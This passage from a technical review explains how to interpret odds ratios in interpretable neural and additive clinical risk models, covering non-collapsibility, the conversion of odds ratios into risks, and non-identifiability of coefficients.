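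Training fits the coefficients, thresholds and image network together by maximizing the probability the model assigns to the observed categories. To keep the thresholds in order, the model learns the first one directly and builds each later one by adding a positive number to the previous one.

The image network's output can also be read as a difference. Kook and colleagues trained a model to predict a person's age group from a photograph and their sex. The output was 5.1 for a photograph of Meryl Streep at 41 and 10.1 for one at 67. Swapping the first photograph for the second therefore multiplies the predicted odds of an older age group by $e^5$, or about 150. This odds ratio measures how much the photograph affects the prediction, but doesn't identify which facial features cause the effect.

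To test the coefficients, the researchers added ten artificial predictors to more than 23,000 photographs. Six had true odds ratios of 1.5, 2 or 3, or the inverse of these, and four had no effect. The model recovered the true values, apart from a slight bias towards no effect. This is good evidence that a large image network does not by itself distort the coefficients, but the artificial predictors were unrelated to the photographs, so the test does not cover related inputs such as age and a brain scan. If the scan shows age-related brain shrinkage, the image network can absorb part of the effect of age, and $e^{\beta}$ for age then measures only the rest. One way to prevent this is orthogonalization, which removes from the image term whatever the tabular predictors can explain.

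Kook and colleagues also tried a more flexible model in which the image shifts each threshold separately, so that $t_k$ becomes $t_k(\text{image})$ and $\eta$ disappears. The coefficients $\beta$ keep their meaning, because the thresholds still cancel when the image is fixed. But the image no longer has a single odds ratio. Replacing image $A$ with image $B$ multiplies the odds of a category worse than $k$ by $e^{t_k(A)-t_k(B)}$, which can differ at every boundary. With seven age groups, one change of photograph therefore has six odds ratios. If the tabular predictors also shift the thresholds, their coefficients disappear too. In the photograph experiment, the simpler model predicted about as well as the one with image-dependent thresholds.

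The same construction works for the time until an event. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* describes a model that adds an image network to Cox regression, the standard method for such data, and keeps the usual hazard ratios for the tabular predictors. The additive model in *ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a hazard curve for each predictor and takes a weighted average of the curves, with weights that depend on all of the patient's characteristics. Because this model adds hazards and not their logarithms, exponentiating the difference between two curves does not give a hazard ratio.

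### Extracting curves from a trained network

The designs so far require the model builder to choose the terms before training. Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019), in *The Partial Response Network*, start with an ordinary network and let it suggest them. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an unrestricted network on all the predictors.
2. Set every predictor to its median and record the log-odds. Then vary one predictor, or two, and record how the log-odds change.
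3. Use these changes as the inputs to a Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and keep the terms that survive.
4. Build a new network that contains only those terms, starting from the weights of the first one.
5. Train the new network further.

If the log-odds are $L(0)$ at the medians, the terms in step 2 are

$$\varphi_i(x_i) = L(x_i) - L(0)$$

$$\varphi_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = L(x_i,x_j) - \varphi_i(x_i) - \varphi_j(x_j) - L(0)$$

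where the predictors not shown stay at their medians. Continuing in this way to groups of three, four and more would reproduce the original network exactly. With 14 predictors, that takes 16,384 terms. The method keeps at most the constant, the 14 single terms and the 91 pairs, on the assumption that the rest is mostly noise.

Each curve is fixed at zero at its predictor's median, unlike the curves of a neural additive model, which have no fixed zero. A pairwise term is zero whenever either of its predictors is at the median. The height of a curve at the value $a$ is therefore the log odds ratio between $a$ and the median for patients whose other predictors are at their medians. If the curve for breathing rate is 0.7 at 30 breaths a minute, a patient breathing at that rate has about twice the odds of one breathing at the median rate.

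In *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues applied the method to 7,532 intensive care admissions, 11.3% of which ended in death in hospital. They started with nine predictors averaged over the first 48 hours, and their final model had seven curves and four pairs. All four pairs involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Systolic blood pressure had no curve of its own and appeared only in a pair with the coma score. So for a patient with the median coma score, the model gives systolic pressure an odds ratio of 1 at every pressure. The pair affects the prediction mainly when both the coma score and systolic pressure are low.

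The final model ranked patients about as well as the original network. Lisboa and colleagues found that retraining from different starting weights gave almost identical curves. On a diabetes dataset, the same four predictors stayed in the model in all ten runs, and a fifth stayed in four of them. This suggests that training is fairly stable, but every run used the same patients, so we don't know how much the curves would change with a new sample. The method is limited to tabular data.

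### Scoring snippets of clinical notes

Much of what clinicians know about a patient is in free text. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, used an additive model to predict whether intensive care patients would be diagnosed with cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). A large language model first reads each past note and answers whether it contains evidence about a condition or risk factor. If so, it writes a short snippet that describes the evidence. A smaller language model then gives each snippet $j$ a score $s_j$ for each diagnosis. With $E$ snippets, the prediction is

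$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} s_j$$

McInerney and colleagues set the intercept $b$ to the log-odds of the diagnosis among the training patients rather than learning it, so a patient with no informative snippets gets the average risk. One could adapt the model to a hospital where the disease is rarer by lowering $b$ and keeping the scores, if the snippets carry the same weight there.

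The paper calls $s_j$ a log odds ratio, but $s_j$ compares the odds given the snippet with the odds for the whole training population, whereas an ordinary odds ratio compares patients who have a finding with patients who don't. This makes $e^{s_j}$ closer to a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a diagnostic test result multiplies the odds of disease.

Even this reading holds only when the snippet is the only one. Neural additive models usually sum their terms, but the researchers found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets varies. A snippet with a score of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 on its own. Among nine others that score zero, it adds only 0.2 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by 1.22. An irrelevant note can therefore lower a high predicted risk. McInerney and colleagues noticed that individual scores looked inflated and suggest that the model may be scoring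 strong snippets higher to offset the uninformative ones. They asked the clinicians testing the system to judge mostly whether a snippet pointed in the right direction.

Four clinicians reviewed 24 cases. They rated 38% of the top snippets as useful or very useful, compared with 24% when the system ranked the same kind of snippets by the language model's confidence and 26% when it used raw sentences from the notes. In seven reviews, reading the snippets changed the clinician's estimate of how likely a condition was. In two of these, the clinician raised the estimate for a condition that a later note recorded, but the other five concerned conditions that later notes did not confirm. These numbers are too small to show a benefit for diagnosis.

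The snippets can also be false. Of the 108 snippets written by the language model, five contained invented or outdated claims, and the clinicians had rated three of those as useful. One snippet reported a bleeding lesion in the colon that, according to the note, the patient no longer had. Users can see exactly how this model calculates risk from the snippets, but the result can still be wrong if a snippet is false. Anyone using such a system should be able to open the original note from each snippet.

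### Choosing a design

For tabular data, the natural alternative to all these networks is a logistic regression with splines. It is also an additive model, with the same equation, and differences along its curves are interpreted in the same way. Standard software fits it quickly and draws a confidence interval around each curve. Kook and colleagues compared the two kinds of curve on wine ratings. At high sulphate levels, which few wines had, the network's curve levelled off, while the spline curve dropped but had an interval wide enough to be consistent with no effect. Readers could tell from the interval that the data were thin there, but the network's curve gave no sign of it.

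Splines are often flexible enough. In the intensive care comparison by Xiong and colleagues, the C-statistic on the larger database was 0.812 for a spline model and 0.813 for a neural additive model. Walters and colleagues found that most of their patients lay on nearly straight stretches of the curves, which explains why even straight-line regression did well. Results also depend on the software. A sparse spline model in the same study scored lower than straight-line regression (0.739 against 0.785), although splines can represent straight lines. The likely cause is the way that program fitted or penalized the curves.

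Splines and neural networks both fit sudden jumps poorly, such as a change in risk at a laboratory value where doctors start treatment. For this reason, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses additive models built from decision trees.

The table assumes that the builder has enough patients to fit the simpler model in the last column and compare it on the same test data.

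| Data | Number of predictors | Interactions | Design | When regression with splines is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | A few to a few dozen | None, or a few known in advance | Logistic regression with splines | This is the starting point |
| Table | Dozens, with curves of unknown shape | None expected | Neural additive model | It predicts about as well, or readers need intervals around the curves |
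| Table | Up to a few dozen | Some, but nobody knows which | Partial response network, or an additive model with a few selected pairs | Clinicians can name the likely pairs in advance |
| Table, with jumps at treatment cutoffs | Dozens | Few | Additive model built from trees | The cutoffs are known and can enter as yes-or-no predictors |
| Table, with one predictor of main interest | About 15 others | Between that predictor and the others | INNER | A few interaction terms capture the differences between patients |
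| Scan plus table | One image and a few tabular predictors | None between the image and the table | Semi-structured model | A measurement from the scan, such as lesion size, predicts as well as the image |
| Clinical notes | A varying number of snippets | None between snippets | Snippet model | The important facts can be put in a table |

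## Reading an odds ratio as a change in risk

An odds ratio describes a change in odds, but patients and clinicians usually want to know the change in risk. To convert one into the other, they also need the patient's baseline odds, because the same odds ratio can mean a large change in risk for one patient and almost none for another.

### From odds to risk and back

The conversion has three steps:

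1. Turn the starting risk $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$. INNER users can skip this step because the network gives baseline odds directly.
2. Multiply the odds by the odds ratio, once for each unit of change in the predictor.
3. Turn the new odds $o$ back into a risk, $o/(1+o)$.

In the opioid study, a patient with baseline odds of 0.12 and an odds ratio of 1.31 per point of pain has a risk of opioid use of 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, when they have no pain. At a pain score of 8, the odds are $0.12 \times 1.31^8 = 1.04$ and the risk is 1.04/2.04, or 51%.

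| Pain score | Odds | Risk | Percentage points added by the last point of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 10.7% | |
| 1 | 0.16 | 13.6% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 26.1% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 44.3% | 6.5 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 51.0% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 64.1% | 6.4 |

Each point of pain multiplies the odds by 1.31, but the eighth point adds more than twice as much risk as the first. A small change $b$ in log-odds changes the risk $p$ by roughly $b \times p(1-p)$. This change is largest at a risk of 50%, where it equals $b/4$, so dividing a coefficient by four gives the most that one unit can add to the risk. The coefficient for pain is $\ln 1.31 = 0.27$, so one point of pain can add at most 6.75 percentage points.

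van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023), in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, show why this matters for treatment. They imagine a cholesterol drug that halves the odds of cardiovascular death within ten years. A 60-year-old male smoker with high blood pressure and a 40% risk would drop to 25%. A 50-year-old woman with a risk below 1% would gain less than half a percentage point. A doctor might reasonably recommend the drug to him and not to her, although the odds ratio is 0.5 for both.

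The conversion also needs an accurate baseline risk. In Lee and colleagues' mortality network, the odds ratio for age 81 against age 69 is 1.18. For a patient whose true risk is 0.8%, this adds about 0.14 percentage points. If the calculation starts from the network's uncorrected risk of 45%, the increase appears to be about 4 percentage points.

### When an odds ratio approximates a risk ratio

The risk ratio is the risk at one value of a predictor divided by the risk at another. People often read an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio, so that 1.31 becomes "31% more likely". If $p_0$ is the baseline risk, the three steps above combine into

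$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times \text{odds ratio}}$$

When $p_0$ is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1 and the two ratios are nearly equal. As $p_0$ grows, the risk ratio moves towards 1.

| Baseline risk | Risk ratio if the odds ratio is 0.5 | If it is 1.31 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.27 | 2.50 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 1.20 | 1.88 |
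| 50% | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) repeats a common rule of thumb that an odds ratio approximates the risk ratio well when the outcome occurs in fewer than 10% of patients. It adds that the gap between the two ratios also grows as the odds ratio moves away from 1. At a baseline risk of 10%, reading an odds ratio of 1.31 as a risk ratio introduces little error, but reading an odds ratio of 3 as "three times the risk" overstates the effect, because the risk ratio is 2.5.

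The error can be very large when the outcome is common. Understanding Uncertainty's *How can 2% become 20%?* describes a Daily Mail headline that blamed statins for a 20% increase in muscle problems. The study behind it had estimated an odds ratio of 1.19, but the risks were 85% without statins and 87% with them. Knol and colleagues discuss a trial of breathing support for very premature babies in which a poor outcome occurred in 89.0% of one group and 94.3% of the other. The odds ratio was 0.49, but the risk ratio was 0.94.

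Knol and colleagues also checked 288 trials published in five leading medical journals in 2008. Of the 193 with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio for it. None of the 24 explicitly called it a risk ratio or warned readers against doing so.

### The dispute over cardiac catheterization

The best-known case of this misreading began with an experiment reported in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999). Each of 720 primary care physicians watched a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actors wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. The researchers randomly varied the patient's race, sex, age, type of pain and test results. Each physician then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into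 the heart to look for blocked arteries.

The physicians referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of black patients. They also referred 90.6% of men and 84.7% of women. The odds of referral were therefore 9.6 and 5.5, and the paper reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for both race and sex (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.9). A newspaper reported that black people and women were "40% less likely" to be referred. The risk ratio is 84.7/90.6 = 0.93, so they were 7% less likely.

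The averages also obscured which patients were referred less often. When Schulman and colleagues analysed the four combinations of race and sex, black men and white women had the same odds of referral as white men, while black women had an odds ratio of 0.4 (0.2 to 0.7). The averages imply that physicians referred about 79% of black women and 91% of everyone else, a risk ratio of 0.87. The evidence that only black women were referred less often was suggestive but not conclusive (P = 0.06 for the interaction).

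Three doctors made a similar point in a letter to the journal that July. According to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, they wrote that physicians had referred nine in ten patients in three of the groups and eight in ten black women. The researchers conceded that "the concept of odds ratios" had probably caused confusion.

The correction to 7% has its own weakness, because a risk ratio depends on which outcome is counted. Every patient in the experiment had an abnormal stress test, so the outcome that matters might be a missed referral. Physicians failed to refer 15.3% of black patients and 9.4% of white patients, so black patients were 63% more likely not to be referred. The odds ratio does not have this problem, since swapping the outcomes gives its reciprocal. If the newspaper had printed the two percentages, readers could have calculated any of these comparisons.

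### Why the population's odds ratio can be smaller

Suppose a risk factor triples the odds of an event for every patient. Half the patients have a baseline risk of 5% and half have 50%. The factor is equally common in both halves, so there is no confounding. A study compares 2,000 patients who have the factor with 2,000 who don't. Each group includes 1,000 patients from each half.

1. Without the factor, 50 low-risk and 500 high-risk patients have the event. That is 550 of 2,000, and the odds are 550/1,450 = 0.38.
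2. With the factor, the odds in the low-risk half rise from 0.053 to 0.158. The risk is 13.6%, so 136 patients have the event.
3. In the high-risk half, the odds rise from 1 to 3. The risk is 75%, so 750 patients have the event.
4. Together, 886 of the 2,000 patients with the factor have the event, and the odds are 886/1,114 = 0.80.
5. The odds ratio for the whole population is 0.80/0.38, or about 2.1.

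The conditional odds ratio, which compares patients with the same baseline risk, is 3. The marginal odds ratio, which compares the two whole groups, is 2.1. Both are correct, and they would differ even in an infinitely large randomized trial. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility.

| | Low-risk half | High-risk half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the factor | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
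| Risk with the factor | 13.6% | 75% | 44.3% |
| Odds ratio | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Risk ratio | 2.73 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Risk difference (percentage points) | 8.6 | 25 | 16.8 |

*Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2023) plots the risk without a factor on the horizontal axis and the risk with it on the vertical axis. All groups with an odds ratio of 3 lie on one curve, which bows upwards between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). A mixture of two such groups lies on the straight line between their points, which runs below the curve, so the mixture's odds ratio is less than 3. At a baseline risk of 27.5%, the risk with the factor is 53% on the curve but 44% for the mixture. Groups with the same risk ratio, or the same risk difference, lie on a straight line, so a mixture of them lies on that line too.

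The population's risk difference is the simple average of the risk differences in the two halves, (8.6 + 25)/2 = 16.8. Its risk ratio is also an average of the two halves' risk ratios, with more weight on the half with more baseline events. The population's odds ratio of 2.1 cannot be an average of the two halves' odds ratios, because both are 3.

The size of the gap depends on how much patients differ in baseline risk. If the high-risk half had a baseline risk of 10% instead of 50%, the marginal odds ratio would be 2.95. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives an example without confounding in which 22.5% of people develop a disease and adjusting for sex moves the odds ratio only from 2.43 to 2.50. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, on combining trials with different patients, Campbell and Jansen (2026) suspect that the resulting bias is usually small compared with sampling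 error.

That is less reassuring for a risk model, because the gap between the conditional and marginal odds ratios can widen as the model gets better at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. In an extreme example from *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020), patients' risk ranges from almost zero to almost 100% depending on a single predictor. The conditional odds ratio for treatment is 10, and the marginal one is about 1.6.

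### Adding a strong predictor or an image

Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression to the 4,000 patients above with the risk factor as its only predictor. The coefficient is $\ln 2.1 = 0.74$. The hospital then adds a scan, and an image network learns to tell the two halves apart. The coefficient rises to $\ln 3 = 1.10$, although the factor still affects every patient as it did before. Someone who compares the two models could wrongly conclude that the scan had revealed a stronger effect.

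If the image network accounts for part of the factor's effect, as with age and brain shrinkage, the coefficient moves towards zero instead. An unchanged coefficient could therefore result from two changes that cancel.

Analysts often decide whether to adjust for a variable by checking if adjustment changes the coefficient of interest. Pearce warns that analysts who rely on this check can mistake non-collapsibility for confounding. In Sidebotham and Jones's simulated surgery patients, for example, the odds ratio rose from 1.97 to 2.26 after adjustment, which could reflect non-collapsibility, confounding or both.

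The same issue arises in randomized trials when statisticians adjust for a risk score from a machine-learning model. Li, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials*, show that adding such a score makes a treatment effect easier to detect. But it also usually moves the odds ratio further from 1 and can increase its standard error. The larger standard error does not indicate a loss of precision, because the adjusted and unadjusted models estimate different quantities. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that develops such scores.

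The opposite mistake is to use a trial's marginal odds ratio in a model for individual patients. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath found that developers of some breast cancer and cardiovascular models had used relative effects from trials this way. In the example above, applying the marginal odds ratio of 2.1 to a patient with a baseline risk of 50% gives a risk of 68% instead of 75%. For a patient with a baseline risk of 5%, it gives 10% instead of 13.6%. The gap between the marginal and conditional odds ratios is largest when patients' risks vary widely, which is also when individual predictions are most useful.

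The formula for converting an odds ratio into a risk ratio can fail for the same reason. It is exact for one patient, or for a group with the same baseline risk. If an analyst combines the conditional odds ratio of 3 with the population's average baseline risk of 27.5%, the formula gives a risk ratio of 1.94, but the population's actual risk ratio is 1.61. Knol and colleagues used this formula in their survey and acknowledge that it exaggerates risk ratios in this way.

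### Averaging predicted risks over patients

To describe a whole patient group, it is safer to average predicted risks than to average odds ratios. For pain in the opioid model, the procedure would be:

1. Choose the patients to describe, such as everyone who had surgery at the hospital last year.
2. Set every patient's pain score to 3, leave the other predictors as recorded, and average the predicted risks.
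3. Set every pain score to 4 and average the predicted risks again.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The result is an average marginal effect, here the average change in predicted risk for one more point of pain. Some software instead averages the slope of the risk curve, which for each patient in INNER is $b(Z)\,p(1-p)$. The two versions are close when one unit is a small change. Despite the word "effect", neither version shows that reducing pain would change opioid use.

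Dividing the two average risks gives a marginal risk ratio, and converting both to odds before dividing gives a marginal odds ratio. Willard, Golchi and Moodie (2022), in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials*, give an example where the conditional odds ratio is 5 and the marginal odds ratio, calculated from the averaged risks, is 4.1. The procedure needs only predictions, so it works on any network, including one that takes an image as input. It also lets a hospital compare models that use different predictors. In the scan example, both models give the same average risks, 27.5% and 44.3%, and the apparent increase in effect disappears.

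An average can still mislead a clinician about an individual patient. In the earlier table, the average difference is 16.8 percentage points, but half the patients have a difference of 8.6 points and the other half have a difference of 25 points. A report should therefore include the spread, or separate averages for patients at low, middle and high baseline risk.

Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* that averaging odds ratios rather than risks can change which treatment looks better. In the earlier example, the two halves have baseline risks of 5% and 50%. Suppose treatment A has an odds ratio of 0.5 for everyone, while treatment B has an odds ratio of 0.2 in the low-risk half and 0.8 in the high-risk half. Averaging the log odds ratios gives an odds ratio of 0.4 for B and 0.5 for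 A, which favours B. But 17.9% of patients would have the event on A and 22.7% on B, because B works best in the half with few events to prevent. A hospital that had to give everyone the same treatment and wanted the fewest events would choose A. A clinician who could choose for each patient would give B to the low-risk half and A to the rest.

Averages also depend on the mix of patients. In a calculation from *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), half the population has a characteristic that affects the outcome and half has one that changes the treatment's effect. The marginal odds ratio ranges from 0.33 to 0.51, depending only on how often the two characteristics occur together. Anyone who reports a marginal odds ratio should therefore describe in some detail the patients it averages over.

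Researchers have also tried to recover odds ratios from models with no readable coefficients. *Estimating the odds ratio from the output scores of machine learning models* (2026) tests ten estimators on studies of temperature and health. With gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, 87% of the estimates fell inside logistic regression's 95% confidence intervals. With random forests, which average many larger trees, the share was 0%, 60% or 13% depending on the dataset. Agreement with logistic regression is a limited test because a flexible model's estimates might differ when it captures a real nonlinear relationship or interaction.

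### The case for keeping odds ratios

For a network that adds up log-odds, an odds ratio describes exactly how the model works. In INNER, for example, a patient has one odds ratio for pain but ten different risk differences. Someone checking the model needs the odds ratio, even if the clinician using the model sees only risks.

The same odds ratio can also apply at any baseline risk. A risk ratio of 2 cannot apply to a patient whose baseline risk is 60%, because the resulting risk would be 120%. Phillippo and colleagues note that models built directly on risk ratios or risk differences need interactions to avoid such impossible predictions. Campbell and Jansen cite Doi and colleagues, who call the odds ratio "portable" across populations for this reason. In a 2022 reply cited by Pearce, Xiao and colleagues wrote that odds ratios are "far from portable".

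An odds ratio can be constant, but it isn't necessarily so. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath cite a review of 125 meta-analyses in which odds ratios were more stable than risk differences, but this doesn't show how they compare with risk ratios. *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests* (2023) cites several meta-analyses in which risk ratios carried over most reliably between populations. It also cites two papers that describe settings where other measures are probably more stable.

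Some of this disagreement may come from data in which the risk ratio and the odds ratio are both almost constant. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of blood pressure drugs on strokes over five years. The risk ratio was 0.6 both for patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and for those with a baseline risk of 20%. The odds ratios were almost constant too, at 0.60 and 0.55. The risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. At a baseline risk of 60%, a risk ratio of 0.6 would give a treated risk of 36%, while an odds ratio of 0.6 would give 47%. A study would need patients at such high risk to clearly distinguish a constant risk ratio from a constant odds ratio.

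Colnet and colleagues argue that which effect measure stays constant across baseline risks depends on how the treatment works. If a drug prevents four in ten strokes at every baseline risk, the risk ratio is always 0.6. Their example of a harmful treatment is Russian roulette, where one pull of the trigger kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived, so the ratio of survival probabilities is always 5/6. The odds ratio varies with baseline risk in both cases.

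If the data cover a wide range of baseline risks, a model builder can test whether one odds ratio applies across that range. One way is to fit one model with a constant odds ratio and another in which the odds ratio varies with the other predictors, as in INNER, and compare their calibration in low-risk and high-risk patients. If the constant model predicts too much benefit or harm in either group, its odds ratio does not apply across the range, even if odds ratios have been stable in other studies.

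## Checking whether the data settle the coefficient

Converting an odds ratio into a risk assumes that the data determine the odds ratio, but sometimes they don't. Two models can predict equally well with different coefficients or curves, which statisticians call non-identifiability. The choice between them then depends more on the fitting method than on the patient data.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

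In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms, some based on decision trees and others on splines or step functions. The average C-statistics of the four best algorithms were within 0.002 of each other, but the curves these algorithms produced often disagreed.

In one dataset, the task was to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida. Three models had C-statistics between 0.742 and 0.745, but one showed almost no effect of race, while the spline model showed a strong one. The first of these two models uses an algorithm that always improves the most informative predictor next, so it can assign the effect of race to correlated predictors. Overall accuracy is almost the same either way. When Chang and colleagues removed race from a similar model that spreads effects over more predictors,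 the average loss rose by only 0.1%, although it rose by 6% among the 31 Asian defendants.

Chang and colleagues also predicted deaths among 24,508 intensive care patients. The tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg, where doctors may start more aggressive treatment, while the spline curve had no dips. The tree-based models could have created these dips, because they still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 when the researchers simulated outcomes from a smooth curve. A dip is therefore a reason to look at treatment records, but not yet evidence of a treatment threshold.

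### Shifted constants and correlated predictors

The simplest ambiguity is that a constant can be moved from one shape function to another. This leaves every odds ratio unchanged, and centring each curve on its average over the training patients removes the ambiguity.

Concurvity, the dependence among predictors that lets one curve stand in for others, does change the odds ratios. Suppose two standardized blood tests always give the same value, and the log-odds of death rise by 0.8 when both rise by one unit. These three models make identical predictions:

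| Coefficient for test A | Coefficient for test B | Odds ratio for A | Odds ratio for B | Odds ratio when both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.23 | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| 2.0 | −1.2 | 7.39 | 0.30 | 2.23 |

Test B can look harmful, irrelevant or protective. The data settle only the last column.

Curves can have the same problem. If a function $h_i(x_i)$ of one predictor is close to a sum of functions $h_j(x_j)$ of the others, the model can add any multiple of $h_i$ to the first curve and subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the other curves. A correlation table may not show this. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, simulated a predictor that was symmetric around zero and a second predictor equal to its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but when a neural additive model learned a curve for each, the curves'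 outputs had a correlation of 0.92. A clinical equivalent would be a patient's temperature and its distance from normal.

Perfect dependence between inputs is rare, but when dependence is strong, a model can still predict well while estimating the inputs' separate effects poorly. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for continuous outcomes. Let $\rho$ be the highest correlation that any function of one input can have with any function of the other. The mean squared error of an estimated effect can be up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the predictions, excluding noise that no model could predict. This factor is about 5 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 when $\rho = 0.99$.

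Adding more patients sometimes helps. A very flexible network can imitate the effect of an unrelated predictor on the training patients alone, but it will eventually fail to do so as the sample grows. If one input completely determines the other in the whole population, no sample size will separate their effects.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that a model may predict almost as well with a wrong predictor as with the right one. They simulated seven predictors, three of which, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, directly affected the outcome. $X_5$ was the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise. A neural additive model had a root mean squared error of 0.528 with the three correct predictors and 0.539 when they replaced $X_5$ with $X_3$. Across five random starts, the standard deviations of these errors were 0.012 and 0.009, so the gap is about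 the size of the variation from training. Even a perfect model would have an error of 0.5 because of noise in the outcome.

The second model's plots contain a curve for $X_3$ and none for $X_5$. They describe that model correctly, but anyone who read them as a list of what drives the outcome would name the wrong predictor. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing domain experts several good models instead of one. A clinician may know that one laboratory value is a by-product of another, which cannot be learned from the prediction error.

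### Interactions that absorb main effects

A model with pairwise terms needs a rule for dividing effects between the predictors' separate curves and the interaction heat maps, because part of a curve can move into a heat map. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) propose in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that an interaction may contain only what the separate curves cannot represent. When they applied this rule to trained models, the predictions stayed the same, but some effects changed so much that they contradicted the originals.

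*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the procedure for one pair of predictors. It subtracts each row's average from the heat map and adds it to the curve for the row predictor, does the same for the columns, and then centres the curves. The averages can give more weight to cells with more patients. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) instead encourages the separation during training, so the separation is only approximate.

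The weighting makes the result depend on the patient mix. Suppose obesity lowers the log-odds of death by 0.2 in patients without kidney disease and raises them by 0.8 in patients with it, and is equally common in both groups. If 10% of patients have kidney disease, the purified main effect of obesity is $0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times 0.8 = -0.1$, an odds ratio of 0.90. If 50% have it, the main effect is 0.3, an odds ratio of 1.35. The model's predictions for individual patients are the same in both cases. A purified curve therefore needs a description of the patients it was averaged over, and where an interaction is strong, it is safer to publish the odds ratio for each group.

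### A network that also sees the predictor

Semi-structured models have a similar problem. Suppose a model has an ordinary coefficient $\beta$ for age $x$, and age is also among the inputs $z$ of its network $\eta$. For any number $\delta$,

$$\beta x + \eta(z) = (\beta - \delta)x + \big(\eta(z) + \delta x\big)$$

The network can learn the term $\delta x$, so the data do not determine $\beta$. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) simulated models of this kind with true coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5. Without a constraint, the estimates were usually off by more than 1.5, the average size of the true coefficients. In an example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the network took over almost all of the linear effect.

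Rügamer's remedy is to orthogonalize after training:

1. Train the whole model without constraints.
2. Regress the network's output on the tabular predictors, using all the training patients.
3. Add the resulting coefficients to the model's own, and keep only the residual as the network's term.

If the fitted coefficient for ten years of age is 0.1, and regressing the network's output on age shows a rise of 0.4 over ten years, the corrected coefficient is 0.5. The odds ratio goes from 1.11 to 1.65, and the predictions stay the same. An older method applies the same projection during training, which can worsen predictions. On one benchmark, its mean squared error was 113, compared with 14 for the method that applies the projection after training.

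*deepregression* (2021), a software package that applies the orthogonal projection by default, stops the network from learning a straight-line effect of age, but the network can still learn an interaction between age and another predictor. A single odds ratio for age can therefore be wrong for some patients.

Orthogonalization also changes what the coefficient means. Suppose the network's input is a brain scan that shows age-related shrinkage. After the projection, the coefficient for age includes the part of the scan's effect that varies linearly with age. The coefficient then compares patients of different ages whose scans are equally unusual for their age, rather than patients with the same scan. Both comparisons can be useful, but readers need to know which one they are looking at.

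To compare patients with the same scan, Pfeuffer and colleagues train the network on some of the patients, then refit only its last layer, together with the tabular predictors, on the others. They then swap the groups and average the results, which is called cross-fitting. They tested this by predicting high alcohol consumption from UK Biobank brain scans, after resampling the training data to create a misleading association between consumption and age. On age-balanced test data, the C-statistic of a network that did not control for age fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Refitting recovered most of the loss, but only when the two steps used different patients. In simulations, the method could not recover the image's effect when the other predictor could be determined completely from the image.

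A simpler precaution is to keep the predictors of interest out of the network's inputs, as Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do in *Interpretable Deep Regression Models with Interval-Censored Failure Time Data*. They also fix the network's average output at zero and derive large-sample theory for the coefficients. Excluding the predictor works well for one such as randomly assigned treatment, but an image network can often estimate a patient's age from the image even when age is not an input.

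### Penalties that choose one answer

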